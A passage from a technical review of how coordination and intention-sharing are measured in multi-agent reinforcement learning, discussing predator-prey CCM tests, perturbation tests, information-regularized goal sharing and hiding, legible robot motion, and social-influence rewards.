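The pendulum may still affect the predators indirectly through the prey. If the prey dodges the pendulum, the movements of predators that follow the prey will partly reflect the pendulum's motion, even if they don't react to it themselves. The Chasers are a check on this because they react only to the prey. Their CCM score was indistinguishable from zero, so the indirect effect seems to matter little, at least with a prey that trained against Chasers.

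For the Spring predators, the score rose clearly as CCM used more of each episode, which is the sign of a real influence. For the learned predators, it barely rose. Barton and colleagues say that the pendulum's influence on them might be marginally stronger than on the Chasers, but that the effect is too weak for a strong conclusion. The learned predators, which earned by far the highest reward, therefore looked almost as uncoupled as the Chasers, which could not coordinate at all.

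### What the missing response leaves open

The experiment supports the claim that high reward doesn't guarantee coupling. Better individual hunting could account for a large gap in reward. *Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021), a later study from the same laboratory, compared Chasers with *interceptors*, which aim for where the prey is heading and ignore other predators. Against one trained prey, three Chasers averaged 0.15 hits per episode of 1,000 steps and three interceptors averaged 1.55. The better pursuit rule increased hits about tenfold without any coordination between the predators.

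The double-pendulum test can't establish the further claim that the learned predators hunted without regard to one another. By the end of training, their partners were always hunting, so a partner that swings about and ignores the prey is outside that experience. Suppose a predator has learned to cut off the prey's escape on the right when a team-mate closes in from the left. Its trajectory would show no response to a team-mate that never closes in, even though it might respond all the time in normal play.

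The laboratory's other work gives reason to take this seriously. Asher and colleagues list a modified team among the situations where learned policies fail to generalise. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022), a study of a similar pursuit game, concludes that a trained policy may contain effective behaviours that appear only when conditions differ from training. A policy's behaviour with one unusual partner is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with others.

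The Spring predators don't have this problem, because their springs pull on them whatever the partner is doing. Their high score shows that CCM can detect a coupling that is always on, but not that it would detect one that operates only in certain situations.

A score computed over 2,000 steps could also miss brief coordination. Cardei and colleagues built their task-allocation environment so that agents coordinate at a few decision points and not at every step. If hunting is similar, two predators might respond to each other for a few steps just before a catch and act independently the rest of the time. The test episodes were also 80 times as long as the training episodes, so even without the pendulum the predators may have spent much of the test in unfamiliar positions.

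The test would also fail to detect fixed roles, as it does other fixed conventions. If one predator always guards the left side of the arena and another the right, replacing one with a pendulum will not change what the other does. Fernandez and colleagues found some evidence of complementary roles. In each of two trained teams, they gave all three predators a copy of one member's policy. Over 1,000 episodes, the original team scored more hits than three copies of any of its members. Mixing strategies does not always help, since swapping one of three interceptors for a Chaser cut the average from 1.55 hits to 1.16. The learned policies therefore seem to have complemented one another, though unfamiliar partners could again explain part of the drop, since each policy was playing with copies of itself instead of its usual teammates.

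Finally, the ten test episodes varied the starting positions but not the training, so they are weak evidence of what MADDPG predators learn in general. Other training methods may produce more coupling. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) reports pursuers that exchanged more than twice as much information through their positions as pursuers trained with baseline methods.

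### Moving a team-mate in a predator's observations

In 2019 the laboratory's researchers compared learned and fixed-strategy predators on a fuller set of behavioural measures, and this time they reported evidence of real coordination among the learned predators. They also varied the number of predators, expecting the average CCM score to fall as the team grew because each predator would spread its coordination over more partners. But a lower average wouldn't necessarily mean a less coordinated team. Three predators form three pairs and six form fifteen, so the average over pairs could fall by half while the total more than doubled.

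Two years after these studies, Fernandez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to say definitively whether such agents learn to specialise, or even to consider their team-mates.

By then the laboratory had a more direct test, which *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes in detail. In the hunt, each learned predator receives its own position and velocity, the relative positions of its team-mates, and the relative position and velocity of the prey. The researchers record an episode of normal play. They then give a predator's network the same observations with one team-mate's apparent position shifted, and check whether the network picks a different action. With two team-mates, five sizes of shift, and three directions (horizontal, vertical or both), each time step yields 30 altered versions. The researchers discard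 any that would put the team-mate outside the arena.

This answers the main objections to the pendulum. The partner is still hunting, the prey hasn't moved, and only one input has changed, so any difference in the action must come from that input. In a second task, where two reconnaissance agents try to get past a gun turret, the shifts were at most 0.3 in an arena 2 units wide, which keeps most of the altered observations fairly plausible. The test still doesn't detect fixed roles. A change of action shows that the policy uses the team-mate's position, but not that this helps to catch the prey.

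The scoring is less convincing than the design. For each component of velocity, the test computes a percentage change

$$\omega=\frac{v-v'}{v}\times 100$$

where $v$ is the predator's velocity in normal play and $v'$ its velocity after the shift. The same change of 0.04 counts as 10% when $v$ is 0.40 and as 400% when $v$ is 0.01. Zaroukian and colleagues remove outliers partly for this reason.

They then average the signed horizontal and vertical changes, so real responses can cancel out. For example, if a predator moving at 0.40 in both directions turns slightly, to 0.36 and 0.44, its changes are 10% and −10%, which average to zero even though it reacted. Taking the absolute value after averaging, as the hunting study did, doesn't fix this. Measuring the length of the change in velocity would avoid both problems.

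The researchers also divide one agent's score by another's to show which affects the other more. The ratio can reveal a leader and a follower, but two agents that barely react to each other can have the same ratio as two that react strongly.

### Training on the CCM score

If coordination doesn't reliably emerge from reward, one could reward it directly. Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, proposed doing this with CCM in the same hunt. They would add the CCM score to training as a second reward or as a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The experimenter would set a threshold, and the agents would learn to coordinate up to that level.

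Barton and colleagues expected that agents with the lowest possible threshold would pursue the task at their partners' expense. With the highest possible threshold, agents would probably produce "high dimensional oscillations between agent actions that ignore task demands", meaning that the predators would respond to one another in elaborate ways and ignore the prey. Barton and colleagues expected useful coordination somewhere in between, and suggested varying the threshold to see how coordination affects performance.

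Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and it would face practical obstacles. CCM needs a long series, whereas the hunting agents trained on episodes of 25 steps. If a long episode gets only a single score, it is hard to tell which of an agent's actions earned it. A series recorded during training would also mix data from many policies.

The choice of score would also matter. If agents earned reward for plain CCM between their trajectories, they could raise their score by all chasing the prey in the same way. Training against a pendulum would prevent that, but it would teach the predators to react to a partner that doesn't help them.

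Researchers have instead trained agents on quantities that are easier to compute at each step. Roy and colleagues used the predictability of team-mates' actions, with the mixed results described earlier. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to the spirit of the CCM proposal. It rewards agent $i$ for affecting its team-mates:

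$$r^i_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{ex}}+\alpha\sum_{j\neq i} CI^{i,j}$$

Here $r_{\text{ex}}$ is the team's reward from the environment, $CI^{i,j}$ is the influence of agent $i$'s current action on agent $j$'s next state, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The bonus arrives at every step, so it is clear which action earned it. But influence on another agent's *state* is broader than influence on its *choices*. An agent that shoves a team-mate aside changes the team-mate's next position, even if the team-mate's policy takes no account of it.

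### Chasers and blockers from simple rules

Biologists call hunting collaborative when predators take complementary roles, for example when one lion chases the prey and another blocks its escape, and many have thought that this requires advanced cognition. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (eLife, 2024), Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues asked whether such roles could arise without such cognition. Their simulated predators learned independently, with no shared critic, and each treated the others as part of the environment.

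The study varied the number of predators from one to three, their acceleration relative to the prey's, and whether a catch rewarded all the predators or only the one that made it. When the predators could accelerate at least as fast as the prey, a lone predator succeeded in about 99% of episodes, so it had little need for help. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore focused on predators with 80% of the prey's acceleration.

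To judge whether the groups did better than a collection of individuals, they used the formula

$$H_n=1-(1-H_1)^n$$

where $H_1$ is the success rate of a lone predator and $H_n$ the rate expected from $n$ predators whose chances are independent. If a lone predator succeeded 20% of the time, for instance, two should succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. The simulated groups beat the prediction by a wide margin, except for pairs in which only the catcher received a reward.

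This comparison is more informative than the success rate alone, but it doesn't show that the predators responded to one another. A prey that flees from one predator may run into another by accident. The formula leaves this out because it treats the attempts as separate, although they all involve the same prey.

The evidence for roles comes from maps of where each agent spent its time. When two predators were rewarded individually, both their maps resembled the prey's, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. When they shared the reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator followed the prey while the other waited in a few places, apparently to block its path. When three predators shared the reward, one of them also had a map that was almost uncorrelated with the prey's (0.03).

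But shared reward may not be essential to good hunting. Tsutsui and colleagues found that three predators were about equally successful whether or not they shared the reward. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, using a different learning algorithm on a similar task, found sharing neither necessary nor sufficient for coordinated hunting. Their individually rewarded predators did better than those that shared, especially when the hunt was difficult, partly because sharing lets some predators leave the work to others.

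Tsutsui and colleagues then wrote simple rules by hand and found that these produced similar behaviour. Each predator checks whether it or its partner is closer to the prey. It then picks from a short list of moves based on the answer and on whether a certain distance is below 0.4 (the arena is 2 units across). One predator can chase, take a shortcut or approach, and the other can chase or wait in ambush. The rules contain no plan and no model of the partner's intentions.

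These rules are simple, but they still involve a response, because each predator takes its partner's position into account. They also show how the double-pendulum test can fail. The ambusher waits only when its partner is closer to the prey. If a pendulum that doesn't hunt replaces the partner, the ambusher will usually be closer, so it will usually chase. The pendulum would then have little effect on the ambusher's path, even though the ambusher's role in a normal hunt depends on where its partner is. Shifting the partner's apparent position during a normal hunt should reveal this dependence, if the shift is large enough to change which predator seems closer.

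It is less certain whether the *learned* predators follow anything like these rules. Tsutsui and colleagues found that, with shared reward, activity in the last layers of the networks varied with the distances between the predators and the prey. In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer objected that this was only a correlation, and that a causal claim would require changing the internal representations to see whether behaviour changed as predicted. Another pointed out that a network without an explicit model of its partners might still have an implicit one in its weights.

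Tsutsui and colleagues accepted both points. They changed their claim that distance-dependent representations "mediated" the predators' decisions to say that the two were "related". They also narrowed their claim about cognition, saying only that the agents had no explicit mechanism comparable to *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others. They tested the predators against an unfamiliar prey by having ten people control it with a joystick, and larger groups still caught it more often. However, they did not test the predators with an unfamiliar partner or run the network intervention the reviewer had described.

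## Alice and Bob: actions that reveal or hide a goal

Every predator in the hunt could see the prey, so none had to infer the others' goal. In many teams, though, only one member knows the goal. If two warehouse robots have no radio and only one knows which shelf needs emptying, the other must infer the shelf from how its partner drives. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) studies this situation with two agents, Alice and Bob. At the start of each episode, the environment picks a goal at random and shows it only to Alice. Bob has to infer it by watching her.

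Bob can be a partner, whom Alice should help, or a rival, from whom she should hide her goal. Unusually, Alice trains alone, without meeting Bob or having a model of him, which suits cases where practice with other agents would be expensive or dangerous. As in the training objectives described earlier, Strouse and colleagues add a weighted information term, $\beta I$, to the return from her solo task. Here $I$ is *goal information*, the mutual information between her goal and what she visibly does. The term rewards her for revealing her goal when $\beta$ is positive and for hiding it when $\beta$ is negative.

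CCM compares two agents' trajectories, whereas goal information depends only on Alice's policy and could be computed even if Bob were absent. It measures how much Bob could learn about Alice's goal from her actions. A separate test is needed to show whether he responds to them.

### Action information and state information

Strouse and colleagues define goal information in two ways. *Action information*, $I(A;G\mid S)$, is how much Alice's action reveals about the goal to someone who already knows her state. *State information*, $I(S;G)$, is how much her state reveals about the goal.

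Like any mutual information, action information is an average of KL divergences. Write $\pi_g(a\mid s)$ for Alice's policy under goal $g$. By the definition of conditional mutual information,

$$I(A;G\mid S)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_g p(g\mid s)\sum_a \pi_g(a\mid s)\log_2\frac{\pi_g(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}$$

The innermost sum is the divergence of Alice's policy from $p(a\mid s)$, which is how she acts in that state when we average over goals. Strouse and colleagues call this average the *base policy*, $\pi_0$, and think of it as her habit when she doesn't know the goal. Since $p(s)\,p(g\mid s)=p(g)\,p(s\mid g)$, the formula becomes

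$$I(A;G\mid S)=\sum_g p(g)\sum_s p(s\mid g)\,D\big(\pi_g(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

To estimate it, one runs episodes with random goals, computes the divergence at every step, and takes the average.

There is a catch in the base policy. For the two formulas to agree, $\pi_0$ has to weight each goal by its probability given the state, $p(g\mid s)$. Strouse and colleagues weight it by its overall probability, $p(g)$:

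$$\pi_0(a\mid s)=\sum_g p(g)\,\pi_g(a\mid s)$$

This makes no difference in states that Alice visits equally often under every goal, but in other states it can make the score too high. For example, if she goes to the left edge of a room only when the goal is on the left, anyone who sees her there already knows the goal. Her next action reveals nothing new, but the formula can still assign it up to one bit.

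State information has a similar form:

$$I(S;G)=\sum_g p(g)\sum_s p(s\mid g)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid g)}{p(s)}$$

Action information assumes that Bob can see Alice's actions, which is unrealistic if they are, say, the torques in a robot's joints. State information assumes only that he can see where she is, but computing it requires counting how often she visits each state under each goal. Exact counting is easy on a small grid but impossible with continuous states, so Strouse and colleagues suggest replacing the counts with estimates from an approximate density model.

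State information also doesn't depend on the order in which Alice visits the states. If she patrols a loop clockwise under one goal and anticlockwise under the other, she visits every square equally often under both goals, so her state information is zero. But an observer who remembers her previous position can tell which goal she has. Action information captures this difference because her action in every square depends on the goal.

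### How the measure changes Alice's policy

Alice learns by adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of her policy in the direction that raises her objective. Writing $D_g(s)$ for the divergence in state $s$ under goal $g$, the gradient of action information has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta I=\sum_g p(g)\sum_s \big[\nabla_\theta\, p(s\mid g)\big]\,D_g(s)\;+\;\sum_g p(g)\sum_s p(s\mid g)\,\nabla_\theta D_g(s)$$

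The first term leads Alice to states where her actions will reveal more about her goal. The second makes her action probabilities differ more between goals in the states she already visits.

The first term looks hard to compute, because the states Alice reaches depend on how the environment works, and she may not know that. The solution is the one that ordinary policy-gradient learning uses for reward. Strouse and colleagues treat the divergence as a bonus at each step,

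$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\beta\,D_g(s_t)$$

and let trial and error do the rest. If an action leads to revealing states later in the episode, the return that follows is higher and the action becomes more likely. The full update at each step is then

$$A(t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)+\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_g(s_t)$$

where $A(t)$ is the amount by which the return, bonuses included, exceeded a learned estimate of it. With a negative $\beta$, the same update favours states where Alice can act alike under every goal.

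The update for state information is more awkward. It gives Alice a bonus for being in a state that is more common under the current goal than overall, and it also makes that state rarer under the other goals. The second part requires the algorithm to estimate, from an episode with one goal, what would have happened with another. It does this by multiplying the ratios of the action probabilities under the two goals at each step, and these products tend to become erratic in long episodes.

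### Four steps that reveal more than there is to know

Take a state where two goals are equally likely. Alice goes left with probability 0.8 if the goal is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right, and otherwise goes right. The base policy is an even split, and under either goal the divergence from it is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.54-0.26=0.28\text{ bits}$$

Suppose Alice makes four such choices in a row, each independent of the others once the goal is fixed. The bonuses add up to 1.11 bits. But there are only two goals, both equally likely, so Bob can't learn more than 1 bit about the goal however long he watches.

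The sum is too high because it credits every step as if Bob had seen none of the earlier ones. After one step to the left, he already gives the left-hand goal a probability of 80%, and after two, 94%. A third step to the left tells him little more. The table compares the bonus at each step with what Bob learns from it on average:

| Step | Bonus (bits) | New information for Bob (bits) |
|---|---|---|
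| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.11 | 0.69 |

The undiscounted sum of the bonuses is never less than what Bob could learn about Alice's goal from the whole episode. A low sum therefore guarantees that Alice has hidden her goal, but she may not have revealed it even if the sum is high. This makes the measure safer for hiding goals than for sharing them.

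The bonus also doesn't depend on when Alice signals. Only the discount factor, which was 0.8 in the experiments and reduces the value of later rewards, gives her an incentive to signal early.

A natural fix is to measure the information in the whole trajectory at once. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does this for a person whose goal a robot doesn't know. Its measure, *goal revelation*, is $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, where $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state $s$. Goal revelation can't exceed the entropy of the goal, so it avoids the overcount. It can fall short of that limit if different goals lead to the same behaviour, or if different behaviours lead to trajectories that look alike. For example, if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, a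 trajectory can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal.

For Alice and Bob, though, this repair ignores when Alice reveals her goal. If she always reaches the correct goal, she has fully revealed it by the end, even if she hid it until her last step. To tell an open Alice from a secretive one, we would need to measure how much her trajectory has revealed about the goal by each step.

### A race to the corner

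Strouse and colleagues tested goal information on a 5-by-5 grid. The goal is either the top left or the top right corner. Reaching the correct corner earns 1 point, reaching the wrong one loses 1, and either ends the episode. Alice and Bob start on random squares.

Alice first trained alone for 100,000 steps. With $\beta=0.025$, she learned to go left from most squares when the goal was on the left and right when it was on the right, so her first move revealed the goal. With $\beta=-0.025$, she walked up as far as she could under both goals and turned only when she had to. This route is no longer than the other, so she hid the goal without losing any reward. With $\beta=0$, her policy was a mixture of the two that depended on the random details of training. Using state information instead of action information produced much the same policies, because moves on this grid always succeed and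 so her positions reveal her actions.

The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob, whose network took her positions and moves as input and kept a memory of them. They trained five Alices for each value of $\beta$ and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported only the best of the ten. When Alice hid the goal, Bob took about 30% longer to reach it than when she shared it, and her chance of reaching it first rose by a similar amount. The results for $\beta=0$ were in between, though closer to those for sharing.

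Picking the best of ten Bobs makes sense for measuring how well a capable partner or rival could do, but it doesn't show how a typical one would do. Results barely varied between runs when Alice shared her goal, but varied much more when she hid it. Strouse and colleagues take this to mean that hiding makes Bob harder to train. If so, some of the 30% may come from Bobs that hadn't finished learning rather than from a lack of information.

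### Paying for secrecy with a longer route

On the grid, Alice could hide the goal without going out of her way. In the second game, hiding it requires a longer trip, but she has a reason to make it. There are two doors, one of which is the goal, and each agent needs a key to get through. Alice can pick up a key that fits only one door, or travel further for a master key that opens both. She keeps whichever key she reaches first. Bob has a shorter path to the doors, so if Alice heads straight for a door-specific key, he can infer the goal and get there before her.

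When $\beta$ was 0 or 0.25, Alice took the shortest route and never picked up the master key, and Bob beat or tied her in about 100% of episodes. When $\beta$ was −0.25, she learned the master-key route in about half of the training runs. In those runs, Bob won or tied much less than half the time.

So an agent that trains alone can learn to give up some reward for secrecy that helps only when a rival appears. But half the runs failed. Although the penalty made the longer route worthwhile, the learning algorithm didn't reliably find it, so a designer would have to check each trained Alice.

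### From available information to a correct guess

Strouse and colleagues describe their two measures as upper bounds on how well Bob can infer the goal. The bound holds when action information is zero, because if Alice acts the same way under every goal, an observer has no better than an even chance of guessing which of two goals she has. When action information is above zero, the average action information per step understates what Bob can learn by watching for longer (0.28 bits against 0.69 in the example), so the bound must be calculated from the whole trajectory.

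Even if the ceiling is correct, Bob may fall well short of it. Strouse and colleagues note, for example, that his policy may be too simple to decode all the information in Alice's behaviour. But the Bobs in the experiments had a network with memory and trained with the same Alice for 200,000 steps, so they had ample opportunity to learn her habits.

Bob can learn more about Alice's goal on average and still guess wrong more often. Strouse and colleagues argue that when there are two goals and Bob is rewarded for guessing correctly, raising goal information is equivalent to raising his expected reward, because his uncertainty grows with his chance of being wrong. The relationship between uncertainty and error holds for each of Bob's beliefs, but not always for averages over many beliefs. Suppose one Alice reveals her goal completely in half of all episodes and not at all in the others. Bob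 learns 0.5 bits on average and guesses wrong 25% of the time. If another Alice leaves him with 80:20 odds in every episode, he learns only 0.28 bits but guesses wrong 20% of the time.

A signal doesn't have to make sense to a newcomer. Strouse and colleagues note that an Alice who shares her goal can sometimes go up instead of sideways, as long as she does so under only one of the two goals. A Bob who has trained with her will know that going up signals that goal, which a person watching for the first time couldn't tell.

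Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take this to its extreme. Imagine an interface that gives its user the intended one of two outcomes 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that has nothing to do with the goal. Its goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If we now swap the outcomes, the user never gets what they want, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal just as well. In Alice's case the ordinary task reward guards against this, since she earns nothing for revealing a goal that she fails to reach. (MAVEN, which a later section describes, replaces the goal with an arbitrary code shared by the whole team, so it doesn't matter which label goes with which behaviour.)

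Low goal information doesn't prove concealment either. Strouse and colleagues point out that a 2017 algorithm by Teh and others also keeps an agent's policies for different goals close to a common base policy, but does so to let the agent reuse what it learned for one goal when pursuing another.

### Legible motion

Roboticists had already studied how to reveal a goal through movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bases its approach on a model of the observer, which Strouse and colleagues avoid. It calls a robot's motion *legible* if someone watching can quickly and confidently infer its goal, and *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. These properties can conflict when two objects are close together. The predictable way to grasp one is to reach straight for it, but an observer can't tell at first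 which object the robot is reaching for. Swinging the hand out to one side is more legible but less predictable.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Every path has a cost $C$, such as its length, and the observer considers costlier paths exponentially less likely. Once the robot has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's probability for goal $G$ is, to a good approximation,

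$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp\!\big(-C(\xi_{S\to Q})-C^*(Q\to G)\big)}{\exp\!\big(-C^*(S\to G)\big)}$$

where $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path so far and $C^*$ is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. A goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the path so far would be for a robot heading there.

For example, suppose two objects are each 10 units from the robot's hand and cost is distance. The hand moves straight towards the right-hand object until it is 7 units from it and 8 from the other. The path so far and the distances from the start are the same for both goals, so they cancel out. The odds are therefore $e^{-7}$ to $e^{-8}$, or about 2.7 to 1, and the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 73%. If the hand had swung out to the right, it might be 7.5 units from the right-hand object and 9 from the other. The probability would then be 82%, but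 the path would be slightly longer.

The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives the true goal $G^*$ along the way, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes as

$$\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid\xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

with a weight $f(t)$ that is larger early in the movement. This score avoids several problems of goal information. It takes account of what the observer has already seen, since a probability near 100% has little room to rise. It favours early signals. And it depends on the observer picking the *correct* goal, so a private code earns nothing.

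This approach depends on the model of the observer, which can be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa found that a robot can exaggerate its motion so much that people become confused and less confident about what it is doing, even though the model still rates the motion as highly legible. They therefore limited how far the robot could stray from predictable motion. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly designed such observer models by hand, and proposes learning them from data.

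*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) applies legibility to teams of learning agents. In one task, a leader and a follower must collect six food items on a grid. Both must be at an item to pick it up, and only the leader knows the order. The follower uses Bayesian inference to work out the next item from the leader's moves. A legible leader is trained with a reward for actions that are more probable under the current objective than under the others. On seven grid sizes, with about 250 simulated runs per condition on each, teams with a legible leader finished at least as fast as teams with an efficient leader.

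This is good evidence that revealing a goal can help a team even when the agent revealing it takes a less direct route. The follower also uses a general method of inference, whereas Bob had to learn the habits of one particular Alice. But the leader's reward depends only on the current state and action, so, like action information, it doesn't account for what the follower has already inferred.

Other recent work changes what the agent reveals, or to whom. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) considers a robot that helps a person and has no goal of its own. The robot's movements reveal which goal it infers the person has, and the amount of control it takes over signals how confident it is. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026), Enriquez Fernandez and Bird trained agents to make their state easier for an observer to estimate from their actions, with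 minimal impact on performance in an aircraft-tracking problem. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses Dragan and colleagues' observer model to plan both legible and illegible motion in front of several observers.

### How much delay a secret costs

Alice's detour for the master key raises the question of how much time an agent must spend to keep its goal secret. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017) answered this question in *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal* for an agent moving through a network to a secret location. An adversary sees every move and knows the agent's strategy, including how it randomises, but not the outcome of the random choices. The adversary gets one guess and wins by naming the right location by the time the agent arrives.

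The simplest case is a network where every location connects directly to every other. The agent picks $k-1$ decoys at random and visits them and the goal in random order. Even if the adversary knows which $k$ locations the agent will visit, its guess of the goal is right with probability only $1/k$. The agent reaches the goal after about $k/2$ steps on average, so doubling this delay roughly halves the adversary's chance of guessing correctly.

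Much the same holds for any connected network. Let $d$ be the greatest distance between two locations, $w$ the average number of steps the agent is willing to take, and $q$ the adversary's chance of winning when the agent uses its best strategy. If all locations are equally likely to be the goal, then

$$\frac{1}{2w+1}\le q\le\frac{2}{w-d}$$

With $d=5$ and $w=45$, for instance, the risk is between 1.1% and 5%.

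The lower limit holds because, if an agent arrives within $w$ steps on average, there is some step at which it arrives with probability at least $1/(2w+1)$. The adversary can wait for that step and guess that the goal is wherever the agent is. For the upper limit, the agent chooses a stretch of path containing the goal so that all locations on it are nearly equally likely to be the goal. It can then announce the whole stretch to the adversary and still keep the risk within the upper limit.

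Strouse and colleagues' penalty has no such guarantee, and they leave open when their method would reach the best possible trade-off. The comparison is loose, though, because the adversary only has to name the goal, whereas Bob has to race Alice to it. On the 5 by 5 grid, Alice could also hide her goal for a while without lengthening her route, because the shortest routes to the two corners can share their first few steps.

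*Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (Erturk and Xu, 2019) extends the result to an agent whose moves sometimes go astray, like a van that runs into closed roads. If the agent keeps returning to a planned path of decoys, each planned step takes longer, which multiplies the total delay. The agent does better to treat accidental detours as decoys, provided the adversary can't distinguish them from deliberate ones. The randomness then adds to the delay instead of multiplying it.

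Recent work on hiding varies the observer. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains an agent to earn reward while keeping a secret from an eavesdropper who knows how the environment works but can't see the agent's actions. Strouse and colleagues designed state information for a similar setting. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must repeatedly hide its destination from an observer that learns. Mutual information already accounts for such an observer, because it is calculated as if the observer fully knew the agent's policy. By contrast, an agent that hides by fooling one fixed observer model has no protection once the observer changes.

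### Disclosed and jointly held intentions

Strouse and colleagues motivate their method partly with a theory from psychology. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues argue that human cooperation depends on more than understanding what others intend. They describe experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one compete for food. The low-ranking animal mostly goes for pieces that the dominant one can't see, which suggests that it knows what the other sees and will therefore go after. It uses this knowledge to compete, but Tomasello and colleagues think only humans have the motivation and ability to form *joint intentions*, in which partners commit to a shared goal and coordinate their plans for reaching it.

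Tomasello and colleagues give the example of a child and an adult building a tower of blocks. The child may add blocks without paying attention to the adult, or may take turns with the adult without sharing a goal. Soon after their first birthday, though, children seem to understand that they and the adult are building one tower and have different roles, such as holding it steady and placing the blocks. Each partner then has both roles in mind and can swap or help if necessary. When an adult stopped taking part in a shared activity, infants from about 14 months sometimes prompted the adult to rejoin and also took the adult's turn. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence.

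Bob responds to Alice, but she never responds to him. The only inputs to her policy are the goal and her own state, so nothing Bob does can change her next move. In the key-and-door game, Alices trained without a penalty had high goal information even though Bob was their rival. They revealed their goal immediately, and Bob used the information to beat them.

Goal information can therefore show that an intention was available to others, but not that anyone shared it. To look for a joint intention, researchers could copy the experiments with infants by stopping Bob halfway through a task that needs both agents and seeing whether Alice tries to bring him back or takes over his part. Alice would need to be able to observe Bob and to have trained on tasks where his actions affect how well she does.

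## Social influence: how far one agent's action changes another's

Goal information depends only on how Alice acts, so it can be high even when nobody is watching her. To find out whether another agent reacts to her, we have to compare what it does with what it would have done if she had acted differently. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a reward. At each step, an agent receives

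$$r=\alpha e+\beta c$$

where $e$ is its ordinary reward, $c$ is its influence on other agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Like the double-pendulum test, the method changes one agent and looks at how the others respond, but it changes only a single action.

### What B would have done otherwise

Suppose agent B has just seen agent A act and is about to choose its own action. A's influence on B is calculated as follows.

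1. Take B's action probabilities, given what A actually did.
2. Work out what B's probabilities would be for each action A could have taken, with everything else unchanged.
3. Average these distributions, weighting each of A's actions by how likely A was to take it. The result is how B would act without knowing A's choice.
4. Compute the KL divergence of B's actual distribution from this average.

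If $z$ stands for everything else that affects B's choice, the influence of A's action $a$ is

$$c=D\Big(p(b\mid a,z)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid z)\,p(b\mid a',z)\Big)$$

If A can affect several agents, its reward is the sum of its influence on each.

For example, suppose A goes left nine times in ten and B copies A with probability 0.9, so B goes left with probability 0.82 overall. When A goes left, B's distribution is (0.9, 0.1), which is close to its average, so A's influence is only 0.036 bits. When A goes right, B's distribution is (0.1, 0.9), and the influence is 1.79 bits. B follows A equally closely in both cases, but A earns more for going right because it does so less often.

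Agent 1's influence on agent 2 is 0.53 bits in the copying team and zero in the lamp team, so social influence distinguishes the two teams, which measures that use only trajectories cannot do.

### From influence to conditional mutual information

The average influence over A's actions, in a fixed situation $z$, is

$$\sum_a p(a\mid z)\sum_b p(b\mid a,z)\log_2\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{p(b\mid z)}=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b\mid z)\log_2\frac{p(a,b\mid z)}{p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid z)}$$

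The two sides are equal because $p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid a,z)=p(a,b\mid z)$. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two actions in situation $z$, and averaging it over situations gives the conditional mutual information $I(A;B\mid Z)$. In the example, the average influence is $0.9\times0.036+0.1\times1.79\approx0.21$ bits.

Jaques and colleagues reward A for the influence of each action instead of the average influence, so that A can learn which of its actions changed B's behaviour. They found that other measures of the difference between the distributions worked about as well as the KL divergence.

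The average is a mutual information, so it is zero if A always takes the same action in a given situation, even if B would react strongly to any other action.

### When the counterfactual is valid

B can only respond to an action that A has already taken. In the basic version of the method, some agents are influencers and choose first at every time step, and the others see their actions before choosing. No agent belongs to both groups, since two agents can't each wait for the other. (VM3-AC, which a later section covers, deals with agents that choose at the same moment.)

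The calculation must also hold fixed everything else that could link the two actions. B's network has a memory, so $z$ has to include its contents as well as what B currently sees. Otherwise, an earlier event that affected both agents could look like influence.

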